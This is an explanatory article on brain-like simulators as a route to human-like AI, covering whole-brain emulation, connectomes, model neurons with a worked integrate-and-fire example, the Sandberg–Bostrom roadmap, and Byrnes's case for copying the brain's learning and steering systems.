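# Brain-like simulators as a route to human-like AI: whole-brain emulation, brain-inspired design and models learned from brain data

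## What a brain-like simulator is and what the argument for it claims

A brain-like simulator is a computer system that reproduces how a brain works or how it responds. Engineers can try to copy a brain's structure cell by cell, work out the algorithms that brains run and program those, or train a model on recordings of brain activity until it predicts what the brain will do next. The most ambitious version is whole-brain emulation, a program that covers nearly all the neurons (nerve cells) of one brain and runs the same processes as that brain. Some researchers think that at least one of these routes leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the cognitive work a human can. Others think that AI can reach AGI, and is getting closer to it, without modeling the brain.

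The idea is about as old as AI. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified mathematical neuron and showed that networks of such neurons could carry out logical operations. In 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built the SNARC, a machine of vacuum tubes and motorised potentiometers that adjusted its own connections by reinforcement. AI and neuroscience then diverged. AI researchers kept the term "neural network" but little of the biology, while neuroscientists built increasingly detailed models of real cells. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for whole-brain emulation in 2008, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reviewed the subject again in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 including neighbouring specialities. Many of these people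 want to understand the brain or test treatments for its diseases, and AI is only one of several motives.

### Neurons, synapses, spikes and connectomes

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, which signals from other cells push up or down. When the voltage rises far enough, most neurons fire a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and runs down the cell's output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike usually releases a chemical that changes the next cell's voltage. Excitatory synapses raise that voltage and inhibitory ones lower it. In the worm *C. elegans*, the simplest animal that brain modellers work on, only a few neurons seem to spike, and the rest appear to rely on smoothly graded voltages.

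Slower processes modify this activity. In neuromodulation, chemicals such as dopamine or neuropeptides change how circuits behave, sometimes within seconds and sometimes over hours. Plasticity, the strengthening or weakening of synapses with use, is the leading explanation of learning and memory.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers make it from a dead brain by fixing the tissue chemically, cutting it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick, photographing the slices, and using software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. A brain model also needs recordings of activity, which require a living animal. At best, researchers can record an animal's activity while it is alive and map its connectome after it dies. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that combine both from the same animal exceptionally rare.

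The animals differ greatly in size. The rounded figures here follow the website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which lists the five species that most of the research uses. The worm's exact count is usually given as 302 neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish, 5–7 days old | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
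| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

Neuron counts understate the jump. The worm has some 6,200 synapses, which makes about 20 per neuron. The fly has around 50 million, or roughly 360 per neuron. In the one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that researchers have densely reconstructed there are about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, over 4,000 for each neuron. (That last ratio is crude, since many of those synapses belong to cells whose bodies lie outside the cube.)

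### The argument, premise by premise

The case for brain-like simulators as a route to human-like AI goes like this:

1. Brains produce general intelligence, and they do it by physical processes.
2. Neuroscience and neurotechnology can measure the processes that matter.
3. Computers can run those processes.
4. A virtual body in a virtual world can supply the input and feedback that a brain normally gets.
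5. So researchers can build a machine with human-like cognition this way.

The opening premise raises few problems, because a human brain is a working example of the intelligence a simulator is meant to produce. The difficulty is that nobody knows which processes are "the processes that matter". Wiring and spikes may be enough, or a model may also need neuropeptides, hormones, and the glial cells that surround neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a central open question that only experiments can settle.

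The phrase has to mean the same thing in both premises, so it also links what must be measured to what must be computed. Someone who says that wiring and very simple neurons are enough has less to measure and compute, but needs evidence that such a coarse model behaves like a brain. Someone who insists on every ion channel can claim much more safely that the model will behave like a brain, but has no obvious way to collect the data. Much of the disagreement about brain emulation stems from this trade-off.

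The premise about bodies gets less attention. The body need not be a robot, because software can turn a virtual scene into activity in the model's sensory neurons and turn the activity of its motor neurons into the movement of a virtual limb, much as a cochlear implant turns sound into signals for the hearing nerve. How good the body has to be is in dispute. Some argue for copying the original body closely, hormones included, because animals and people lose function when they lose sensory or motor signals, and movements learned with particular limbs fit those limbs. But people who lose limbs or live with artificial cochleas keep their memories and personality. The case for a close copy has some force if the aim is to preserve a specific person, but much less if the aim is AGI, because the machine then only has to think well.

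Four camps disagree about these premises. People who want to copy a whole brain need all of them, including the premise about measurement in its most demanding form. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made an early version of their case. As *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes it, researchers would scan the brain region by region and build a working replica of each region as the data came in, until they had emulated the whole brain. As evidence that model neurons are accurate enough, Kurzweil cited an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, in which scientists connected artificial neurons with real lobster neurons in a single network and found that the artificial cells took part in its activity. The experiment is decent evidence that a computer can replace a few cells in a small circuit, but it doesn't show whether anyone can measure a human hippocampus well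 enough to replace it.

The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says that copying a brain requires both a scan of its specific connections and a functional model that can run the scan. Both depend on data. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The people closest to the work therefore see measurement as the weak premise in their own argument.

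Researchers in NeuroAI, which uses findings about brains to design AI and AI to study brains, want the brain's algorithms and don't need to copy most of its cells. *AI-GAs* (2019), a paper about algorithms that generate AI, uses the term "mimic path" for the alternative, which is to recreate animal brains in as much faithful detail as possible. Taking general principles from neuroscience and building them in any form that works is much less work, because it requires only enough measurement to find the principles. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states the premise behind this approach, which is that a better understanding of neural computation will reveal basic ingredients of intelligence and eventually lead to artificial agents that match humans. The paper credits neuroscience with inspiring convolutional networks (long a standard design for recognising images) and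 reinforcement learning (learning from reward), but acknowledges that the guidance often rests on findings that are decades old.

The body premise matters more to this camp, because the same paper looks for the missing ingredients in how all animals sense and move through the world. *Neuro-AI*, from the research organisation Astera, describes today's models as "jagged" and very inefficient compared with a brain that runs on the power of a light bulb. Astera's co-founder, McCaleb (2026), announced over $1 billion for brain-inspired AGI research over the coming decade.

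Training a model on brain recordings requires no wiring diagram and, up to a point, no understanding of how the brain works. This approach relies on measuring activity, and its computing problem is ordinary machine learning. But it needs a premise missing from the list above, that a model which predicts a brain's responses in the recorded situations will also respond like that brain in new ones. Brain activity is also hard to measure. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Ruohan Zhang, the lead author of a review of brain models built for single individuals, says that how much of one living brain anyone can observe and keep up to date matters more than how many cells a computer can simulate.

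Sceptics object for different reasons. Some reject the measurement premise, at least for mammals. Others could grant every premise, and so accept that this route might lead to a machine with human-like cognition, but still consider it a waste of effort, since aeroplanes fly without feathers. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review of the field, reports an argument that the brain is needlessly complex for AGI and that designers should borrow only high-level functions such as reasoning. It also reports the reply that observing and implementing those high-level structures is unrealistic, which leaves low-level structure as the practical thing to copy. That reply is less convincing now that large language models beat humans at many cognitive tasks with an architecture quite unlike the brain's, as Schons, who champions emulation, grants in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

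### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following the 2008 roadmap, distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation, given the same inputs and starting conditions, matches a system's outputs but doesn't necessarily reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write new entries in the author's style, with the author's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the author's brain would either find the memory, because it would contain the memory's physical trace, or report that it had none. The diary model fails because of an information bottleneck.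 A diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have written the same pages.

Whether a program counts as an "emulation" depends on the level of detail. A program that gets every spike right by running the brain's real wiring, with crude approximations of the cells' chemistry, is an emulation at the level of spiking neurons and a simulation at the level of molecules. The diary argument depends on how little information a diary carries about the brain, so it doesn't rule out every model that learns from data. Recordings from a million neurons constrain a brain's state far better than a diary does. How much better is an empirical question, and the early signs are mixed. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that passively recording neurons often isn't enough to determine a model's parameters uniquely. They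 want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and record what happens to the others.

Other sources use these terms inconsistently. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe a whole-brain emulation as a "mechanistic simulation" at the scale of the whole brain. Schons calls large language models successful "brain simulation models", and repeats the point, qualified with "in a sense", in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Yet in his essay in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he denies that they are brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's. That reason fails under this report's definition, which allows a simulation to use any architecture. The report's definitions are still worth keeping because they mark a real difference in how a model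 can be expected to behave in new situations.

When does a model start to count as an emulation? Zanichelli and colleagues set a floor that they call a minimal brain emulation. It has to

- cover approximately all the neurons,
- take its connections from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- include a diversity of cell types,
- use at least point neurons (model cells without any spatial extent), and
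- run on the timescale of neuronal spiking.

Clearing the floor makes a model a candidate. Whether it is an accurate copy is a separate question, which its predictions have to answer.

The website's minimum requirements are weaker than they sound. They mention neither plasticity nor neuromodulation, although the report grades brain models on both. A model with fixed synapses and no dopamine could therefore qualify, but without long-term plasticity it couldn't form new memories, which is a serious gap in a machine meant to have human-like cognition. Schons's stricter standard, "biologically faithful" emulation, adds the growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical signals with feedback, non-neural cells, neurons with several compartments, and a virtual body. He says that no existing model should count as fully accurate.

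The sources give two thresholds for a "whole brain" model. The full text of the report requires 90% of the neurons in the target brain, while the website requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Here, "whole brain" refers to the 90% threshold. The choice can change whether a model qualifies. One prominent fly model contains a little over 127,000 of about 140,000 neurons, or 91%, so it meets only the 90% threshold.

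### From a rate unit to a branching cell

The claim that computers can run those processes means little without a definition of a model neuron. The simplest kind is the rate unit, which is used in ordinary artificial neural networks. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and, without simulating spikes, outputs one number that a neuroscientist can read as the cell's firing rate.

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the simplest model in common use that does spike. It treats the cell membrane as an electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it. One equation describes the voltage *u*:

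τ · du/dt = −(u − E) + R · I

Here E is the resting voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is a time constant that sets how fast the charge leaks away. The first term on the right pulls the voltage *u* back towards rest, and the second raises it. The model also has a rule that when *u* reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets.

For example, a model neuron might have a resting voltage of −70 millivolts (mV), a threshold of −50 mV, a reset to −70 mV, a time constant of 10 milliseconds (ms), and a steady input for which R · I is 30 mV. A computer simulates it in small steps, here of 2 ms. At each step, the computer adds the leak and the input and multiplies the sum by 2/10, the step divided by the time constant.

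| Time | Voltage | Leak | Input | Change over the next 2 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | −70.0 mV | 0 | +30 | +6.0 |
| 2 ms | −64.0 mV | −6.0 | +30 | +4.8 |
| 4 ms | −59.2 mV | −10.8 | +30 | +3.8 |
| 6 ms | −55.4 mV | −14.6 | +30 | +3.1 |
| 8 ms | −52.3 mV | −17.7 | +30 | +2.5 |
| 10 ms | −49.8 mV | | | spike, then reset to −70 |

The voltage rises more slowly as the leak grows, but it passes −50 mV at 10 ms and the cell fires. Solving the equation exactly gives 11 ms, so the coarse steps make the neuron fire about a millisecond early. Finer steps shrink the error but take more computing. With the input halved to 15 mV, the voltage levels off at −55 mV, where leak and input cancel out, and the neuron never fires.

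Now suppose that a single spike from a neighbouring cell arrives through an inhibitory synapse at 6 ms and lowers the voltage by 5 mV. By the same arithmetic, the cell then fires at 14 ms instead of 10 ms, and this delay affects every cell downstream. A rate unit cannot represent these timing effects. With the steady input, it would represent only that the cell fires about 90 times a second.

The basic model needs between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time, according to figures collected by Zanichelli and colleagues, so modellers favour it for very large networks. However, it is less realistic because it cannot fire in bursts and its threshold is fixed. The Izhikevich model restores some realism with a second variable and four adjustable parameters. It can run with almost as few operations, though accurate runs may take hundreds or thousands.

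The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes a neuron at the level of its ion channels, the pores in the membrane through which charged atoms flow. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published it in 1952, based on measurements of a squid's giant nerve fibre. It has separate terms for the sodium, potassium and leak currents, and its sodium and potassium channels open and close depending on voltage and time. These equations produce the spike without a separate rule to insert it. The model has at least four quantities to update and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

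All of these treat the neuron as a single point. A real neuron has branches, and the voltage can differ from one branch to the next. Multi-compartment models divide the neuron into pieces, each with its own equations, and let current flow between neighbouring pieces. Some use thousands of pieces, although two to five may be enough for many purposes. If the branches have active channels, such a model can produce local spikes that never reach the cell body, a form of computation that a point neuron can't perform. Simulations can also track individual atoms, but these usually cover billionths of a second or less, and at most a few millionths, so nobody seriously proposes to simulate a brain that way.

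In a network, the current I into the worked neuron is a sum over every neuron that connects to it, with each one's spikes multiplied by the strength of its synapse. The connectome determines which neurons appear in that sum, but it doesn't directly give the synaptic strengths, the time constant, or the threshold. Electron microscopy, the technique behind nearly all existing connectomes, also captures little about which chemical a synapse releases, and so about whether a connection excites or inhibits. In a connectome-constrained model, the modeller keeps the wiring fixed and either guesses the rest or trains it to fit recordings. Even for a fly, the rest includes tens of millions of synaptic strengths.

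## The case for copying a whole brain

The case for copying a brain still rests largely on a roadmap from a two-day workshop held in Oxford in 2007. In that roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) propose scanning the structure of one particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. They thought this goal was better defined than AI because a copy can be measured against the original brain, while AI researchers at the time had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

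### Scan, interpret, simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom divide whole-brain emulation into scanning, interpretation and simulation. They expected early scans to destroy the brain, as making a connectome still does. The workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Scanning a human brain at that resolution would produce about 1.4 × 10²¹ data points, so the roadmap's plan is to extract the wiring from each batch of images and then discard the images.

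Interpretation turns pictures into a database of parts. Software has to trace the wiring, sort the neurons into types, and estimate the strengths, thresholds and time constants that a connectome leaves out. In the last step, a computer runs the equations for all the parts together and connects the simulated brain to a virtual body in a virtual world.

Sandberg and Bostrom are not very worried about giving an emulation a body. They distinguish an adequate body and world, which give the emulation enough of the right signals to act, from convincing ones, which it would struggle to tell from the originals. They thought the game engines of 2008 were probably adequate for testing. A convincing world would matter mainly for the wellbeing of an emulated person, who might find a cruder one confining. They also warn that a new emulation may need time to learn to use its body.

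### The ladder of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom set out how much detail the equations might need as a series of levels, adapted from one that John Fiala proposed at the workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the one before and adds something.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
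| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules |
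| 11 | Quantum interactions |

In an informal poll, most participants put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. The poll is weak evidence because it covered only a dozen people who had come to a workshop on brain emulation, but the range of answers is informative. By the roadmap's estimates, a human brain at level 5 takes ten thousand times as much computing as one at level 4, so even the consensus view left the size of the project very uncertain.

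An emulation can leave out detail below some level only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that what happens at the larger scale doesn't depend on the details of the smaller one. A laser has scale separation, so physicists can predict how its beam grows and decays without following each atom. In a turbulent fluid, which lacks it, nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if brains are like turbulence at every scale, emulation is infeasible.

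Proponents of whole-brain emulation don't require a copy to match its original spike for spike. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors would soon make the two diverge. But real brains keep working despite noise, so an emulation succeeds if it stays within the range of things the original might have done under the same noise.

The economist Robin Hanson, who also attended the workshop, argues in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that brains should have scale separation because their cells are designed to process signals. A good signal processor has to shut out most of what goes on around it, so a fairly simple model of what each type of cell does with its inputs should be enough. Hanson was replying to a critic who had pointed out that weather and protein folding are hard to predict even when their small-scale physics is known, and that the same could be true of neurons.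 He answers that neither weather nor protein folding is designed to process signals, as brain cells are.

People who make this sort of argument also point out that brains keep working after a knock on the head or a few drinks. This shows that brains tolerate disturbance, but not that a model can leave out the chemistry, because a drunk person's neurons still have all of their chemistry, slightly altered. Hanson's argument is a reason to look for a simple description of each cell, but showing that one exists would take experiments.

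### Can one copy a brain without understanding it?

The roadmap's most attractive claim is that builders could simulate a brain without knowing how it thinks. They would need a database of its parts and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If those are right, thought should emerge from the simulation even if no one can explain it.

Hanson compares copying a brain to moving old software to a new computer. As he explains in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one. Or the programmer can write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and then run the old program unchanged without having to understand it.

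The analogy is incomplete, because emulators work only when programmers know exactly what each instruction of the old processor does. No equivalent specification exists for neurons, so researchers have to produce one by experiment.

To model even one synapse in the cortex from an electron microscope image, the modeller must first work out whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Synapses with a thick, dense patch on the receiving side are mainly excitatory, and those with a thinner patch appear to be inhibitory, though there are exceptions. The sacs of chemical on the sending side give further clues about what the synapse releases.

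The modeller also needs to know how strong each synapse is. Strengthening a synapse probably changes its size and shape, so an image gives some information about strength. But many synapses are "silent", meaning that they lack working AMPA receptors, the proteins that let an excitatory signal take effect. In micrographs they look the same as active synapses. A modeller who went by appearance would give a silent synapse an effect of perhaps a millivolt when the real one has almost none. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the scan may have to detect at least these receptors, for example by staining the slices with fluorescent markers. This kind of labelling was still a problem fifteen years later. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of one uploading plan in which Sandberg took part, a participant names tagging the proteins in cell membranes as the main obstacle.

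The neurons on either side need parameters too. Cells with different shapes probably behave differently, and even cells with the same shape may differ in behaviour. One database of cortical neurons that Sandberg and Bostrom cite records 135 electrical measurements, 234 geometric ones and 51 genetic ones. Different settings of the ion channels can produce the same activity, but the settings that work lie in narrow regions, so the modeller still has to fit them quite precisely.

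In MIRI's interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), Koene, the neuroscientist who coined the term, described a way to get these numbers. He expected the work to need a lot of electrical recording, but thought it less likely that anyone would have to map every protein in an entire brain. Researchers would instead study the molecules thoroughly in representative pieces of tissue, learn how the things they can measure relate to the parameters a model needs, and apply those relations to the rest of the brain. This plan is reasonable, though it already requires a good deal of understanding of how cells work, if not of how thought works.

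Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies what particular brain circuits are for, argues in *8 Examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that understanding the cells isn't enough to copy a brain. His first example is the group of neurons that triggers the release of milk. While a baby suckles, these neurons fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. A one-line rule can reproduce this function, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the individual neurons. The model that did it, in 2008, had to include chemicals released from the cells' dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as inputs.

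Those researchers knew what they were trying to explain, so they could see that a model without pulses was wrong and try again. Someone who copies a circuit without knowing what it does might never notice that the pulses are missing.

Another example is how animals learn to avoid food that made them sick. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food afterwards, but it doesn't learn this if the sickness comes within minutes. In one part of the cortex, a new taste sets off two molecular processes that start after 15 to 30 minutes. One winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds couldn't make sense of the data. An emulated scientist could do without taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes make it easier to return to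 an idea from three hours ago than to one from yesterday, and a scientist does need that ability.

Byrnes also doubts that the brain is built from only a few kinds of component. Emulation seems to save work if a few kinds make up a huge variety of circuits, because researchers then have to characterise only the components. Byrnes thinks there may be about as many odd components as circuits. He puts the circuits at no more than the low thousands, since people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify the whole body. Sandberg and Bostrom report that there might be as many as 10,000 types of neuron. On those figures, working out what each circuit does might take no more work than characterising each component.

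Koene has since moved some way towards this position. He has called his earlier emphasis a bit naive because it assumed that researchers would collect the right data, convert it correctly and put it into the right model, all of which needs testing. Before anyone can ask whether a model is Steve's hippocampus, they have to check that it works like a human hippocampus at all, which requires knowing fairly well how a human hippocampus works. Koene still thinks nobody needs to understand everything about Steve.

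Defenders of the original claim can partly answer this by pointing out that recordings can test a model without a theory of what the tissue is for. If a copied hippocampus produces the same activity as a real one when both get the same inputs, that is evidence for the model, and if it doesn't, the model is wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom planned for such checks, including comparisons between models of the same tissue at different levels of detail. But a recording covers only some neurons for a limited time, and researchers have to choose which neurons to record, for how long, and how closely the model must match. Those choices are hard to make without knowing what the circuit does.

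So copying a brain may not require a theory of how people think, but it does require a good account of its cells and probably a fair account of its regions. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves wrote in 2008 that emulation needs some functional understanding, partly in order to test the simulations. How much it needs is still disputed, and the answer matters for AI. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes argues that people who had learned enough to copy a brain would already understand its learning algorithms well enough to build an AGI, and that somebody would do that before anyone copied a brain. He and the people he disagrees with still want a human connectome as the first step.

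### What comes with the copy

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several degrees of success in copying a brain. A "functional" emulation would show basic brain activity, such as sleep and waking. A "species generic" one would behave and learn like a human, but not like any particular person. An "individual" emulation would keep most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain it copied. They also describe an emulation that can do all the tasks of some normal human job, which is the closest on their list to AGI. They don't analyse it in detail, but an emulation that keeps an engineer's memories and skills should be able to do engineering.

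Supporters of whole-brain emulation expect a copied brain to be human-like because, if memories, habits, motives and values are physical features of a brain, a sufficiently good copy has them too. Nobody would have to write down what humans know or want. Hanson calls such a copy an "em", and the Cato Institute's *The Age of Em* describes it as thinking and feeling much as the original person would. Some people hope that this likeness would also make ems safer than other kinds of AI.

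Memory is the easiest part to test. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still gives the trained response. Motives may be harder to copy. Much of what people want depends on pain, hunger and hormones, which involve constant signals between the body and regions deep in the brain. A copy with a perfect cortex but a poor model of those signals might remember the person's life without caring about the same things.

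Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about what he calls "digital people", thinks an emulated brain would be conscious. He imagines replacing one of his neurons with an electronic device that sends the same signals in response to the same inputs. His behaviour wouldn't change, and he argues that he wouldn't notice anything, since noticing could lead him to say so. Replacing every neuron this way would produce a digital brain that still insists it is conscious. The argument assumes that signals between neurons are all that matters for consciousness, which some philosophers reject. An emulation could do human work whether or not it was conscious, so the case for emulation as a route to AGI doesn't depend on this argument.

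### Digital people

Digital people would differ from biological ones mainly in that they are software. One can copy them, pause them and, given enough computing, run them faster. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would get through a year of thinking in under four days. A company that needed a thousand good engineers could train one and make 999 copies, each with the same skills and the same memory of having been trained. (Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to run at close to normal speed, so the speeding up would come later. Experiments in the physical world would take as long as ever.)

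Hanson concludes that ems would displace humans from almost all jobs once they became cheap enough. Karnofsky imagines that tens of thousands of people first have their brains scanned, and the copies settle in a virtual town of offices, flats and parks. They are legally people. They marry, have children and copy themselves if they can support the copy, and they soon far outnumber biological humans. In a darker version, whoever owns the server can run whatever they like on it, so people make copies of themselves to experiment on or force to work.

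These accounts show why emulation would matter if it worked, but they are poor evidence that it will work soon. Scientific American reports Hanson's guess that cheap enough computers, good enough scans and good enough cell models will probably arrive "within roughly a century". Karnofsky wrote that neuroscience didn't seem anywhere near ready, but he thought digital people might come within decades anyway because advanced AI could speed up the research. On that view, AGI would help to build emulations, so emulation would not be a route to AGI.

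### Small animals first

People working on emulation now have a more modest immediate plan. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed starting with worms and insects, then moving to mice, larger mammals and finally humans, and they saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate at that time. Zanichelli and colleagues keep that order but would use the small animals more specifically to find out what a model can leave out.

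In a "detail-first" strategy, researchers would collect the activity, wiring and molecular make-up of the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies. They could then build a detailed model, remove one ingredient at a time and see when the model stops behaving like the animal. If a fly model works equally well without its neuropeptides, that is some reason to try a mouse model without them, though mice may use the same chemicals differently. Testing this in flies first is much cheaper than scanning a mouse and discovering that the scan missed something essential.

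Meanwhile, engineers would develop the tools needed to emulate mammalian brains. Scanning has to become far cheaper, and the simulations need computers with more memory and faster links between processors. Researchers also need ways to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recordings will cover only part of a mammalian brain for the foreseeable future. Researchers can test these methods on small animals, for example by predicting the activity of a zebrafish neuron from its anatomy and checking the prediction against the living fish.

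Fewer than 500 people work directly on the goal, so the plan also depends on how the work is organised. The report recommends supplementing university laboratories with specialised start-ups and focused research organisations, which are teams set up to build one tool or dataset. Building large datasets takes years of engineering and may produce few papers, so it suits academic careers badly.

Forecasts still put human emulation decades away. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it possible before the middle of the century if level 5 models were enough, with emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. Sandberg later modelled the earliest possible date, based on when a project could afford the computing and when somebody could scan a whole human brain. His model gave even odds that this date would fall by 2064. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, where one of the 2025 report's authors works,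 described human emulation as likely "a few decades away" and estimated that full emulations of the larval zebrafish and the fly would take three to eight years. It said a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre and an unprecedented amount of money.

Eon Systems, a start-up that wants to copy brains neuron by neuron, has a much shorter timeline. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company connected a model of the fly brain to a virtual body and announced that it would emulate a mouse brain within two years, with a human brain as its long-term goal. Eon therefore plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, sooner than the Allen Institute estimates anyone will emulate a fly's. Either the company has a much lower standard for what counts as an emulation, or it expects progress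 that the rest of the field doesn't.

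## The case for copying the brain's algorithms and training them in virtual worlds

Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can copy a brain cell by cell without understanding it, but he is much more optimistic about copying what brains do. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that engineers can find out what a brain circuit is useful for and write ordinary code that does the same thing, even if nobody ever works out how the neurons do it. By "brain-inspired" he means reusing the brain's high-level algorithms, not reproducing its spikes or ion channels. Researchers who take this approach need a good description of how brains learn and what drives that learning, as well as somewhere for the machine to gain experience, which could be a virtual world.

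### Copying the function without the mechanism

Byrnes's first example is a circuit of just 37 logic gates that the engineer Adrian Thompson designed in 1996 using artificial evolution. It did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts. The circuit relied on odd physical effects and ran differently on nominally identical chips. Byrnes expects brains to be full of such tricks. Decades of recording and modelling haven't fully explained how some thirty neurons in a lobster produce the rhythm of its stomach, but one line of code can do the same job, as with the neurons that trigger the release of milk.

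Byrnes thinks this holds for useful circuits in general. A circuit helps an animal by exploiting some regularity in its surroundings, so a person should be able to describe the regularity and program a response to it. He is most confident about the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which he sees as a fairly uniform system for making predictions and choosing actions that bring reward. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, because an instinct might help in 500 situations and do harm in another 499, with no simple rule to explain it.

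He therefore concludes that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to find than those of a worm with 100 neurons. Any quirk of the worm could be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations. With human intelligence, researchers know which abilities they need to explain, including holding conversations and inventing technology. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares the understanding he is after to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Engineers routinely train such networks without knowing what most of their parts do.

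The lobster example makes copying the brain's algorithms look easier than it is, because researchers knew the rhythm they wanted to reproduce before they wrote the code. Nobody has an equally exact description of what the cortex does when someone invents a machine. A known target helps researchers recognise success, but it doesn't tell them which algorithm to write. Byrnes calls his confidence a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries.

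In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind give a different reason for studying brains. The number of possible AI designs is vast and probably very few would reach human-level intelligence, so it makes sense to study the one system that has. The researchers wanted to know what problems the brain solves and which algorithms it uses, and cared much less about how cells carry out those algorithms.

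They expected neuroscience both to suggest new algorithms and to show when an existing one is worth more effort because brains use something similar. One of their examples was elastic weight consolidation, a method for reducing forgetting. A network that learns a new task tends to overwrite what it learned for an old one, whereas some synapses in the brain seem to become harder to change after learning. The method imitates this by pulling each weight toward its old value, more strongly if the weight mattered more for the old task. It hasn't given machines a human ability to keep learning, though, and most AI models still stop changing their weights when training ends.

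### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes describes what he would copy in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI last revised in January 2026. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up over 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes says it "learns from scratch", meaning that, like an untrained neural network, it starts with random settings and produces nothing useful until experience adjusts them.

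The Steering Subsystem is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its contents come mostly from the genes. It runs reflexes such as vomiting and goosebumps, and sends out the rewards and corrections that the Learning Subsystem learns from. A squirrel and a person can have similar learning machinery but acquire very different skills, because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while a person's might reward gaining status.

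The division helps explain why mammals have two visual systems. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands overhead, since the shape is often a bird. Genes can't wire this reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent birds. The reflex needs an inborn visual system, which the superior colliculus in the brainstem provides.

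Byrnes thinks that an AGI would need a good copy of the Learning Subsystem but only a few drives, such as curiosity and perhaps an inclination to pay attention to people and language. Engineers could leave out hunger, fear of spiders and even the social instincts, since high-functioning sociopaths lack some of the usual social instincts and still have general intelligence. This would save a lot of work, but the result might not have human motives. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come sooner or later.

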